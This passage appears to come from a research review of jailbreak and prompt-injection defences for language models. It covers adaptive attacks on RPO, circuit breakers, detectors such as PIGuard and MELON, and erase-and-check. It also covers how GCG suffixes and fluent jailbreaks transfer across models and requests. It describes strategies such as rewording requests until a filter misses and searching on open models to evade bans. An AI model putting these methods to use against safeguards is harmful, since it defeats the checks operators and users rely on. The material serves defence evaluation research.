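The Llama 2 filter misses 8% of AdvBench requests (p = 8%). If 90% of attempts add short suffixes to similar requests, the ASR can't exceed 17.2%. If only 10% do, the guaranteed limit is 90.8%, and the operator has to rely almost entirely on testing.

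## Whether low attack success rates survive an attacker who adapts

An operator who relies on testing needs attacks at least as good as those real attackers will use. Nasr and colleagues want defences tested against an attacker with full knowledge and ample computing power. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could break it in a day.

Many defenders accept in principle that a defence should be tested against an attacker who adapts to it. Robey and colleagues, for example, call an adaptive attack the gold standard for testing robustness. Researchers disagree about how many published defences have faced a serious adaptive attack, and about how much it matters that an attacker with no limits can eventually succeed.

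### Replaying old prompts

In a typical static test, researchers attack an undefended model, then send the same prompts to that model with the defence added. Lin and colleagues ran their main comparison this way. Such a test measures how well prompts transfer from the undefended model to the defended system. A low attack success rate may show only that the old prompts failed to transfer. New prompts made for the defended system might be just as easy to find.

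A "defence" that added the same irrelevant word after every user's message could stop many old GCG suffixes from working, because the search had fitted them to the exact text of the original prompt. The static ASR would then fall sharply, but an attacker who repeated the search with the extra word in place might succeed as often as before.

A static test can also mislead when its prompts don't work on the undefended model either. Nasr and colleagues used a fixed prompt-injection template that never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so each of the seven defences they added to this model had a 0% attack success rate in the static test. When they searched for new prompts, they succeeded on 75% of tasks without a defence and on between 47% and 81% with one.

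Static tests measure protection against people who copy jailbreaks from the internet. This is useful to know, but such protection is much weaker than robustness against attackers who adapt.

### RPO and circuit breakers

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Against most of the 12, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. They used four families of attack: gradient searches over tokens, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write better attacks, an evolutionary search in which a language model revises promising attempts, and human attackers. All four propose a prompt, score the result, keep what works and revise it. For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to succeed.

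Only two of the 12, RPO and circuit breakers, are jailbreak defences. On HarmBench requests, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against circuit breakers. A gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against RPO. Using other attacks, Zhou and colleagues had reported average attack success rates below 20% for RPO on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, with requests from the same benchmark.

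The published example of a successful attack on RPO frames the request as fiction, in ordinary English. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the prompt-based defences and those that worked without them. RPO's protective string apparently blocked particular prompts but not the general approach.

These results rest on a lot of attempts. The attacker model had 32 sessions per request with five tries in each, or 160 tries, and its training continued between sessions. If any of those tries could count as the break, and if they were independent, a success rate of only 2.4% per try would be enough to reach 98%:

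1 − (1 − 0.024)^160 ≈ 98%.

The attacker also read each defence paper's description of its method, and its score used the target's output probabilities, which many hosted services don't reveal. Nasr and colleagues don't give comparable attack success rates for the same models without RPO or circuit breakers. Their results are strong evidence that a determined attacker can beat both defences, but they don't show how much extra work the defences made for the attacker.

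### Detectors and other defences against prompt injection

The other ten defences are meant to stop prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues tested most of them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles material such as emails and chat messages that may contain hostile instructions. The evolutionary search could send up to 800 queries per task.

The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the ASR under adaptive attack for GPT-5 Mini in the last column. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The next four defences are detectors. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request, and reports an attack if the agent still takes the same actions.

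| Defence | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Median queries to succeed | Ordinary tasks completed | Adaptive ASR, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
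| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |

PIGuard and MELON both looked perfect in the static test on Gemini. PIGuard held up better than the other detectors under adaptive attack, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. PromptGuard had almost no effect on ordinary tasks and stopped few attacks. By contrast, Mia and colleagues found that Meta's Prompt Guard blocked every jailbreak and every harmless prompt, so the version or the blocking threshold probably matters a great deal.

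The detectors raised the median number of queries the attacker needed on Gemini from 13 to between 21 and 46. These medians exclude tasks on which the search never succeeded, so they somewhat understate the effort, but even several hundred automated queries cost little.

The search also received each detector's verdict and confidence score after every attempt, whereas a real attacker might see only that the agent had failed. The results for MELON give some idea of how much inside knowledge helps. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without being told about the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it.

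Nasr and colleagues warn that their numbers cannot be used to rank the 12 defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differ. For example, RPO's 98% and PIGuard's 71% come from different tasks. The rows of the table are more comparable, although the Protect AI row omits some tasks that its detector made impossible.

### A contest with 500 people

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants tried to mislead AgentDojo agents with planted instructions, so this too tested prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, then revise their text. According to the paper, they beat every challenge.

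Human participants and an automated search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them could try each combination and the search had only one run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

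The contest is much less informative about how much each defence helped. With MELON, the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. With PromptGuard, the share against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A detector that only blocks text shouldn't make an attack easier, so the rise probably reflects who was trying and what they had already learned. Some defended systems have a reported rate of 0.0%, which must have been rounded down if people did beat every challenge.

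### Expert attackers in a conversation

The best evidence on jailbreaks by human attackers comes from Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They hired experienced testers to attack four defences that change a model's weights, all applied to Llama-3-8B. One of these defences, RR, is a form of circuit breaker. The testers had only a chat window and three settings for the randomness of the answers. Up to three people tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, for at most 30 minutes each. People and a language model then checked the apparent successes.

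The testers achieved attack success rates above 70% against defences with reported rates in single digits. On the three open-source defences, their success rates were 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate for six automated attacks, which counted a success by any of the six. About 92% of the testers' successful jailbreaks took more than one message.

The automated tests also got the order of two defences wrong. Cygnet, a closed-source system, had resisted automated attacks better than RR, but the testers broke it more often. They succeeded on 70.4% of requests to Cygnet, compared with 0% for the automated attacks in its developers' own paper. (That paper used a different set-up, so the size of the gap is unreliable.)

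Successful attacks took an average of 12.6 to 17.3 minutes, depending on the defence. These averages exclude failed attempts, and each attempt was limited to 30 minutes, so they would be low even for a fairly strong defence. Still, attackers with no access to the weights could usually succeed within that limit.

The testers' lack of expertise made more of a difference. Li and colleagues also asked them to recover biological knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and found this hard to do in 30 minutes, so the researchers lifted the time limit. The testers still succeeded less often than against any of the other four defences, although the questions and grading were different.

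### Adaptive tests of certified defences

Neither erase-and-check nor any smoothing defence was among the 12. Nasr and colleagues treat MELON as a defence that depends on keeping a secret from the attacker, and they discuss no bound on its failures, although the paper that introduced it has "provable" in its title. They also skipped some agent designs that fix the plan before reading any untrusted material, because the attacks were guaranteed to fail against these designs on most of the chosen tasks. Such designs limit what an agent can do, so they suit only some tasks, and they don't stop a user from asking for harmful text.

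There is therefore little evidence on how well certified defences withstand adaptive attacks. Robey and colleagues optimised suffixes against a substitute for SmoothLLM and found them no stronger than ordinary GCG suffixes. Lin and colleagues (May 2026) used PAIR to revise prompts directly against the defended models. The table compares both papers' adaptive results with their static ones.

| Defence | Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 |
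|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PAIR | 98% | 12% | 32% | 56% |
| Erase-and-check | PAIR, replayed | 6% | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| Erase-and-check | PAIR, adaptive | 12% | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| Erase-and-check | AutoDAN-Turbo, replayed | 37% | 14% | 34% | 40% |
| SmoothLLM | PAIR, replayed | 52% | 6% | 24% | 34% |
| SmoothLLM | PAIR, adaptive | 60% | 8% | 28% | 40% |
| SmoothLLM | AutoDAN-Turbo, replayed | 52% | 24% | 53% | 56% |

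This looks like a good result for erase-and-check. Adaptation doubled its ASR on Vicuna, but the PAIR figures are all even percentages, as they would be in a test of 50 requests, so the increase may be from three successes to six.

However, the adaptive PAIR attack looks weak. AutoDAN-Turbo, using prompts made without knowledge of the defence, succeeded three to seven times as often against erase-and-check. An attacker who was adapting would at least have switched to the better method. PAIR also succeeded on only 12% of requests to Llama-2 with no defence, so it could show little about how well a defence works on that model. Lin and colleagues don't state how many queries PAIR could make.

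They chose PAIR because their defence has no usable gradients, which rules out an adaptive GCG attack. But the evolutionary search in Nasr and colleagues' study doesn't need gradients either. Testing erase-and-check and SmoothLLM with a search that strong would be much more informative. Until someone does, the 2% to 12% is best read as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

### What adaptation can do to a certificate

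A valid bound holds however the attacker adapts, as long as the attack stays within the set the bound covers, and none of the empirical defences can offer a similar guarantee.

Certificates also come closer than empirical tests to the standard that Nasr and colleagues take from cryptography, where a proof covers every attacker with limited computing power. But a jailbreak certificate covers only prompts of a certain form, and an attacker can simply type a prompt that doesn't have that form. The limit that cryptographic proofs usually assume is harder to escape, because it is hard for an attacker to increase computing power without bound.

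The obvious way for an attacker to adapt is to use a prompt the certificate doesn't cover, for instance by rewriting the request or editing one more token than the certificate allows. Against SmoothLLM, the attacker can look for a suffix that still works after more character changes than the operator assumed. Such a suffix violates the operator's assumption without visibly changing the form of the attack.

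An attacker can also go after the filter, since erase-and-check guarantees nothing for a request that the filter already misses. The 92% that Kumar and colleagues measured is an average over AdvBench requests, whereas an attacker can choose the wording. If each rewording had an independent 8% chance of getting past the filter, then after 30 rewordings the chance that at least one had done so would be

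1 − 0.92^30 ≈ 92%.

Real rewordings are not independent, and the model might still refuse the one that gets through, but the certificate would remain true throughout.

A weak filter can let attacks through even when the attacker doesn't adapt. Chao and colleagues replayed GCG suffixes against erase-and-check, erasing up to 20 tokens, the usual length of a GCG suffix. On Vicuna, 17% of the attacks still succeeded. If the system ran every check, its filter, Llama Guard, must have failed to flag at least 17% of the requests even with the suffixes removed. An adaptive attacker would start with those requests.

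### Limited queries, bans and cost

Defenders reply that real attackers don't have unlimited attempts. A test that allows hundreds of attempts can give two defences almost the same ASR even when one is far harder to beat. If one defence fails on 5% of independent attempts and another on 0.5%, an attacker with 800 attempts will almost certainly break both (the chance for the second is about 98%). But breaking the first takes 20 attempts on average, while breaking the second takes 200. When the ASRs are this close, the number of queries or hours needed for a break is often a more useful measure of robustness.

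Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, and deliberately set aside the question of how hard that was. They also accept that detectors have practical value against unsophisticated attackers.

Bans could make failed attempts expensive. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt gets the account banned with probability d. The chance of success before a ban is

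p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and there are no bans, an attacker has about a 96% chance of at least one success in 160 attempts. If one failure in ten leads to a ban, the chance falls to 17% per account, but an attacker with 20 accounts would still have about a 98% chance overall. Bans therefore help most when new accounts are hard to get and the operator can connect accounts that belong to the same person.

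Robey and colleagues make a different argument about computation, which is that the attacker has to do most of it. They put SmoothLLM's advantage over GCG at five to six orders of magnitude, though their own query counts imply four or five. More importantly, the attacker computes a suffix once and may be able to reuse it, while the operator has to process extra copies of every request, including the harmless ones. The advantage also mostly disappears against attacks like PAIR, which needed only a few dozen queries to break Vicuna.

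The reply about layered systems is stronger, because Nasr and colleagues evaluated each defence in isolation. They say their attacks also got past combinations of guardrails, but they report no success rates for these. At least three of their four detectors were small text classifiers, which are much less capable than the systems some developers now use to check requests and answers together.

Tests of such systems suggest that they take far more effort to break. Participants in Anthropic's public demonstration spent thousands of hours on it, and in the company's later tests even the oldest system had only about one serious breach per 53,000 queries. That figure isn't directly comparable with the few dozen queries in the AgentDojo tests, because a breach meant detailed answers to most of a set of weapons questions, and many of the queries may have been exploratory. Still, the difference is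 too large for definitions alone to explain.

Government testing supports the same conclusion. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a 40-fold increase in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, which is real progress. But many attackers could put in several hours of expert work, and automated techniques like the institute's own could shorten that time again.

Hours also measure only the effort needed for the first break. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, other people can use it on new requests with almost no effort until the developer notices and repairs the system. An attacker worried about bans can search on an open model, which has no accounts or query limits, provided that the resulting prompt still works on the target.

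## How often adversarial prompts transfer across models, requests and templates

An attacker who searches for an adversarial prompt on an open model needs it to work on a different one, and researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how often it does. Zou and colleagues described their GCG suffixes as highly transferable. In 2024, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* claimed that a GCG suffix is inherently universal and transferable, even when the search used only one model and one request. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested suffixes on 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent, and nearly absent on some.

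### The evidence for wide transfer

Zou and colleagues looked for a single suffix that would work with many requests and models. They ran GCG on 25 harmful requests together and combined the losses from several models, so that the search favoured tokens that helped on all of them. Two runs used two sizes of Vicuna, and a third also used two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. They then tested the suffixes on 388 other requests and on commercial models not used in the search. The table gives the attack success rates.

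| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| The three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these four texts | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

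The paper's best-known figures come from the last row, where the attacker could try four texts on each request and any success counted. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. No suffix of ordinary length reached 50% on any of the five models. On GPT-4, 8% of the requests worked with no suffix, so the best single suffix added 26.5 percentage points. The PaLM-2 results also count a success if any of eight answers complied, so the attacker had up to 32 chances per request in the last row.

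An attacker can easily make four attempts, so the last row is a reasonable measure of the risk to these models, though a poor one of how often a given prompt transfers.

In the run with four source models, transfer to commercial models improved during the first half of the search and then declined, although the loss on the source models did not get worse. Zou and colleagues suspect that the suffix had begun to overfit to the source models. Joining the suffixes together also made the attack less successful on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the input and responded with a request for clarification.

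Suffixes often transferred better to open models. The attack success rate, counting the best of the three suffixes, was close to 100% on several models that weren't used in the search, but much lower on ChatGLM-6B. Suffixes made using only the smallest Vicuna model nearly always worked on larger versions.

### The evidence for patchy transfer

Meade and colleagues repeated the search with the same kinds of source: one Vicuna model, two Vicuna models, and two Vicuna models with two Guanaco models. They made three suffixes for each combination and measured

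ΔASR = max(0, ASR with the suffix − ASR without it),

which avoids giving a suffix credit for requests that the model would have answered anyway. Llama Guard judged the answers, whereas Zou and colleagues had relied on a check for refusal phrases.

Six of the 13 models had preference training for safety: two sizes of Llama-2, two sizes of Gemma and two versions of Starling. The mean ΔASR was zero on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling. Suffixes transferred to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, which had only learned from example answers, but they sometimes failed on OpenChat-3.5, which had no preference training for safety either. These failures occurred even though the test reused the 25 requests from the search, which should have made success easier.

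Meade and colleagues then made suffixes on the six preference-trained models themselves, alone and in pairs. None of the nine combinations produced suffixes that worked consistently on other models. Suffixes made on Llama-2-7B failed even on Llama-2-13B, and vice versa, whereas suffixes transferred easily between sizes of Vicuna.

This second experiment is weaker evidence about transfer than it appears, because many of the suffixes barely worked on the models they were made on. Those made on Llama-2-13B raised its ASR by an average of only 4 points, and two of the three made on both Llama-2 models got no harmful answers from either. When a suffix fails on the model it was made on, its failure on other models is better evidence of a weak search than of poor transfer.

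### How much the two results conflict

Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They argue that, although some suffixes do transfer, most runs of GCG fail to find a good one, and suffixes from a given source don't work on most other models.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to count. Zou and colleagues emphasise the best of several suffixes, while Meade and colleagues average over three. The average better predicts whether the next suffix will transfer, but an attacker who can make and test many suffixes needs only one that works. If one suffix in 20 transferred to Llama-2-7B, all nine suffixes in the first experiment would still fail about 63% of the time (0.95^9). The zero results show that transfer to these models was uncommon, but they don't rule out an occasional suffix that works very well.

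The two groups also mostly tested different targets. Preference training can't explain the whole difference, since GPT-3.5 also had it and was the easiest of the five commercial models to break. GPT-3.5 may have been unusually vulnerable to suffixes developed on Vicuna because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

Their judges may have widened the gap, since refusal-phrase checks tend to overcount successes. Meade and colleagues generated at most 64 tokens per answer, so Llama Guard could have missed some answers that would have become harmful only after that point.

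### Transfer rates and ratios

Xu and colleagues define two measures of transfer between models. The transfer ASR, η, is the share of prompts made on a source model that succeed on the target. The transfer ratio compares this with α, the ASR on the source:

γ = η / α.

A high ratio can go with a low success rate. Suppose an attacker makes 200 prompts on a well-defended source, and 10 work on the source while 20 work on the target. Then α is 5%, η is 10% and γ is 2, although 90% of the prompts fail on the target. Another attack with an α of 90% and an η of 45% has a γ of only 0.5, but 4.5 times as many of its prompts would work on the target if the attacker again made 200.

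Some researchers count only the prompts that worked on the source, as Robey (2024) does for PAIR in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. If 8 of the 10 prompts that worked on the well-defended source also worked on the target, the result would be 80%. The same 200 prompts can therefore give a transfer ASR of 10%, a ratio of 2 or a success rate of 80%. The 10% applies to an attacker who sends all the prompts, and the 80% to one who tests them on the source first and sends only those that work.

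None of these figures measures how much an attacker's success rate falls when they don't work on the target directly. A transfer ASR of 10% would be excellent if a direct attack succeeded 12% of the time, but poor if it succeeded 90%.

### Thirteen attacks on three open models

In May 2026, Xu and colleagues reported a much wider test. They made adversarial prompts on DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, then tried them on Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. The average transfer ASR ranged from 3.73% to 43.42%, depending on the attack. Each source ASR in the table is the average across the four source models in the paper's main test.

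| Attack | Method | Source ASR | Transfer ASR | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | Search guided by output probabilities | 74.3% | 43.4% | 0.46 |
| PAP | Persuasive rewriting | 48.1% | 35.8% | 0.90 |
| ReNeLLM | Request disguised as an ordinary task | 78.5% | 32.3% | 0.43 |
| ActorBreaker | Build-up over several turns | 63.1% | 30.6% | 0.62 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Automatic mix of jailbreak strategies | 41.4% | 30.0% | 0.65 |
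| PAIR | Repeated revision by an attacker model | 39.0% | 28.4% | 1.34 |
| Flip | Reversed text | 43.9% | 22.9% | 1.32 |
| Multijail | Translation | 30.0% | 19.2% | 0.95 |
| CodeAttacker | Request placed inside code | 52.9% | 18.0% | 0.42 |
| DrAttack | Request split into pieces | 26.1% | 11.4% | 2.62 |
| GPTFuzzer | Variations on known jailbreaks | 50.0% | 7.8% | 0.31 |
| BON | Many random changes to the text | 18.4% | 4.1% | 0.42 |
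| CipherChat | Encoded text | 29.3% | 3.7% | 0.14 |

DrAttack has by far the highest ratio of transfer ASR to source ASR, but almost nine in ten of its prompts failed on the targets. Its ratio is high partly because it succeeded on only 2.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which makes the ratio for that source very large and raises the average. Dividing DrAttack's average transfer ASR by its average source ASR instead gives 0.44. The same calculation gives 0.73 for PAIR and 0.52 for Flip, the only other attacks with a published ratio above 1.

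These recalculated ratios are rough because the transfer test probably used somewhat different source results from the main test. The published ratio for Flip is higher than the source ASRs in the main test would allow. Still, the ratios suggest that, overall, no attack's prompts worked as often on the new targets as on the models they were made for.

An attack method can also work on many models even if its finished prompts don't transfer. Xu and colleagues measure how unevenly a method's successes are spread when they run it afresh on each of ten models. If α_i is the ASR on model i, their concentration index is

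Σ (α_i / Σ α_j)².

With ten models, the index is 0.1 if the method does equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. GPTFuzzer scores 0.14, the same as a method that works equally well on about seven models and never on the other three. Its average ASR across the ten is 52%, yet only 7.8% of its finished prompts worked on the transfer targets. The two tests used different targets, which may explain part of this gap. Even so, a developer who tested a model only with GPTFuzzer prompts made on other models could badly underestimate the method.

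### Fluent prompts and optimised suffixes

Fluent prompts transferred fairly well in this test. Persuasive rewriting, disguised tasks, multi-turn attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo and PAIR all had transfer ASRs between 28% and 36%, compared with about 4% for encoded text and random changes. LLM-Adaptive, which searches for tokens but also works at the level of the whole prompt, had the highest rate, so an attack can evidently use optimised tokens and still transfer.

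The test doesn't compare fluent prompts with pure GCG suffixes, because GCG was not among the 13 attacks. Earlier success rates for GCG suffixes on GPT-4 range from 1% (Wei and colleagues) to 34.5% (Zou and colleagues' best single suffix). Fluent prompts probably transfer better than a typical GCG suffix, but a fair comparison would need to test both on the same requests and models, with the same judge.

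Fluent prompts can also fail completely on a new model. In Pratap and colleagues' audit, the prompts that often jailbroke Granite never worked on four of the other five models.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied this variation on a larger scale. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts. They then collected ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 open models. The models were from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. A prompt's strength on a source model was the average of its ten scores, and its success on a target model was determined by the highest of the ten.

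Prompts that were stronger on one model were more likely to succeed on another, though the size of the effect depended on the pair of models. An attacker can therefore improve the odds of transfer by testing prompts repeatedly on an open model and choosing the ones that succeed most often.

The main results of Angell and colleagues concern this prediction, not how often prompts transfer. Their score is the chance that a prompt that breaks the target was stronger on the source than a prompt that doesn't. The score could be nearly perfect even if only 1% of the prompts break the target. Counting the best of ten answers also makes a target look easier to break than it would be for an attacker with one attempt.

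### From stronger models to weaker ones

Adversarial prompts tend to transfer better from a model with strong safety training to a weaker one than in the other direction. Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 prompts work on the weaker model and only 15, all among those 60, work on the stronger one. All 15 prompts that broke the stronger model will then work on the weaker one, but only 25% of the 60 that broke the weaker model will work on the stronger one. Real models also have weaknesses of their own, so some prompts that break the stronger model may fail on the weaker one.

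Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found this asymmetry with GCG. Suffixes made on Llama-3.2-1B, which they describe as the better aligned model, worked more often on Qwen2.5-3B than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. But Qwen was also the easiest of their four models to break with its own suffixes, so the result may show only that Qwen is an easy target, not that Llama is a good source of suffixes. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare prompts from a strong source and a weak source on the same target.

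Xu and colleagues suggest that the same asymmetry probably explains transfer ratios above 1. A prompt written to get past a careful model may fail on that model but still work on a less careful one. They conclude that weaker models are at higher risk once attackers can use advanced models to develop their prompts.

Attackers can gain only so much by making prompts on a well-defended model, because they may find none worth transferring. That is roughly what happened when Meade and colleagues made suffixes on Llama-2-13B. Attackers who use a less well-defended open model to break a well-defended commercial one also face the harder direction of transfer.

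### Closed models

All three models that Xu and colleagues used as transfer targets have public weights, so a transfer attack success rate of 43.4% can't be taken as the rate for a commercial service. There, a prompt must also get past any detectors and work despite a system prompt that the attacker may not know. Meade and colleagues put little weight on their own GPT results for this reason, and because the developer might have trained the models against known suffixes.

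The commercial results from 2023 are mostly of historical interest because both the models and the systems around them have changed. The tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 offer some evidence about closed models of 2026. Fixed disguises almost never worked on these two models, which suggests that prompts prepared elsewhere would do badly. This evidence is indirect because a fixed disguise is not the same as a prompt optimised on another model.

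### From one request to another

An adversarial suffix can transfer almost completely to new requests on the same model if the attacker designs it to work on many requests. Zou and colleagues made one suffix for 25 requests on Vicuna-7B and another on Llama-2-7B, then tried each with 100 new requests. On Vicuna, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% for the original requests and 98% for the new ones. On Llama-2, it was 88% and 84%.

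Some of the new requests probably resembled the old ones, because AdvBench contains near-duplicates. Meade and colleagues used five sets of harmful requests, including requests on other subjects. Most of their suffixes also transferred to these requests on models whose safety training used only example answers.

A suffix made for a single request is less predictable. Ball and colleagues ran GCG from 100 random starting points for each of JailbreakBench's 100 requests, producing 10,000 suffixes for each of four models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. They tried every suffix with the 99 requests it was not made for, a total of 990,000 combinations per model. People who checked a sample of the automatic judge's decisions agreed with 98.65% of them.

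Jailbreak success was uneven on all four models. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. Transfer was common on Qwen and much rarer on Llama-3.2. It is therefore too strong to call GCG suffixes inherently universal, though a few come close on a model that is easy to jailbreak.

Ball and colleagues also found suffixes that failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. The original request may have been harder. A test that tries each suffix only on its own request will therefore record some working jailbreaks as failures. Attackers who discard these suffixes lose usable jailbreaks, and developers who discard them lose examples for adversarial training.

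Requests didn't need to be similar in meaning for a suffix found for one to work on another. Similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success on any of the four models, and almost none on Vicuna. Also accounting for differences among individual requests and among individual suffixes raised the share to between 61% and 79%. An operator therefore can't assume that a suffix found for a fraud request is harmless when attached to a request about weapons.

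### Templates and surrounding wording

A chat template marks where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. Users of a hosted model normally can't change the template. Angell and colleagues note that models learn both to follow instructions and to refuse within this format, so a different template could change how reliably a model refuses. A different template could also disrupt a suffix that GCG had fitted to the exact text around it.

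Model families often use different templates, so tests of transfer between families usually change the template and the model together. Zou and colleagues used each target's default template, and many of their suffixes still worked. When a suffix fails in such a test, it is unclear whether the new model or the new template caused the failure. Researchers could isolate the template's effect by running the same prompts on one model with two templates.

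Direct evidence on templates is too limited and mixed to estimate how often a jailbreak still works after the template changes. In one finding, the chat template had opposite effects on attack success for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. The other finding concerns prompt injection, a related kind of attack, which succeeded more often when the templates involved were similar.

Tests of defensive prompts provide more data on system prompts and other surrounding text, but they don't isolate the effect of changing that text. Xie and colleagues' self-reminder lowered the ASR by telling the model to behave responsibly, but part of the drop may have come simply from changing the text around the jailbreak. Testing a neutral instruction of the same length would help to separate the two effects.

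Small changes to the request can also matter a great deal. A member of Zou and colleagues' team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which their attack had failed against GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked. The paper mentions no test of the reworded requests without a suffix, so the new wording alone may explain much of the improvement. Still, a prompt that fails to transfer as written may need only a minor edit, and tests that replay prompts word for word will miss this.

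## Why adversarial prompts transfer

GCG fits a suffix to one model's weights, yet the suffix sometimes works on models with different weights. One explanation is that models represent text in similar ways, so a prompt that keeps one model from detecting harm also works on others. Another is that developers train their models on much of the same internet text, so the models tend to continue a prompt in similar ways. When a suffix fails to transfer, the most likely explanation is that the search overfitted, exploiting quirks that only the source model has.

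These explanations could all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. If shared training data is enough to cause transfer, the same prompts should jailbreak two models trained separately on the same data. If similar representations cause transfer, making two models' representations more similar should increase it.

### The refusal direction

Much of the evidence about representations concerns a pattern in a model's activations called the refusal direction. To find it, researchers record the activations at the last token of many harmful and harmless prompts, in one chosen layer, and take the difference between the averages:

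v = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts.

Arditi and colleagues identified this direction in 2024. They found that subtracting it from a model's activations reduced refusals of harmful prompts, and that adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The direction therefore affects whether the model refuses, as well as distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

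Ball and colleagues used the refusal direction to define three possible predictors of transfer. If a is the list of activations for a bare request and a′ is the list with a suffix attached, the predictors are

- how strongly the request activates refusal: a·v
- how far the suffix pushes against refusal: a·v − a′·v
- how far the suffix shifts the activations sideways: the length of the part of a′ − a at right angles to v.

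Suppose activations had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then v, the difference between these averages, is (2, 0). A harmful request at (4, 1) activates refusal with a strength of 4 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 8. If a suffix moves the request to (1, 3), that strength falls to 2, so the push is 6. The second number rises from 1 to 3, so the sideways shift is 2. The average harmless prompt also has a strength of 2, so the request now looks harmless along v. A suffix that moved the request to (4, 3) would have the same sideways shift but no push.

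### What predicts a suffix's success

Ball and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the 990,000 combinations of request and suffix they tested on each model. The table shows the coefficients with all three predictors in the same regression. The last column shows the share of variation in success that the predictors explain, including their effects in combination.

| Model | Request activates refusal | Suffix push | Sideways shift | Variation explained |
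|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 69% |
| Vicuna-13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 | 19% |

A coefficient of 3.05 means that a one-standard-deviation increase in the push multiplies the odds of success by e^3.05, or about 21, when the other predictors are at their averages. The push had a large positive effect on all four models, though the request itself mattered more on Vicuna. The sideways shift was associated with more success on every model when it was the only predictor, but its effect became negative on Vicuna and Llama-2 when the regression included the others.

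By comparison, how similar the requests were in meaning explained less than 5% of the variation, and less than 1% when a separate language model measured the similarity. The comparison favours the push, because Ball and colleagues measured it with the suffix already attached to the new request. The push shows what a successful suffix does inside a model, but it doesn't explain why a suffix made on one model would do the same inside another.

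The pattern held for suffixes made on Llama-3.2 and tried on Qwen. From Qwen to Llama-3.2, too few suffixes worked to detect a significant effect in the regression.

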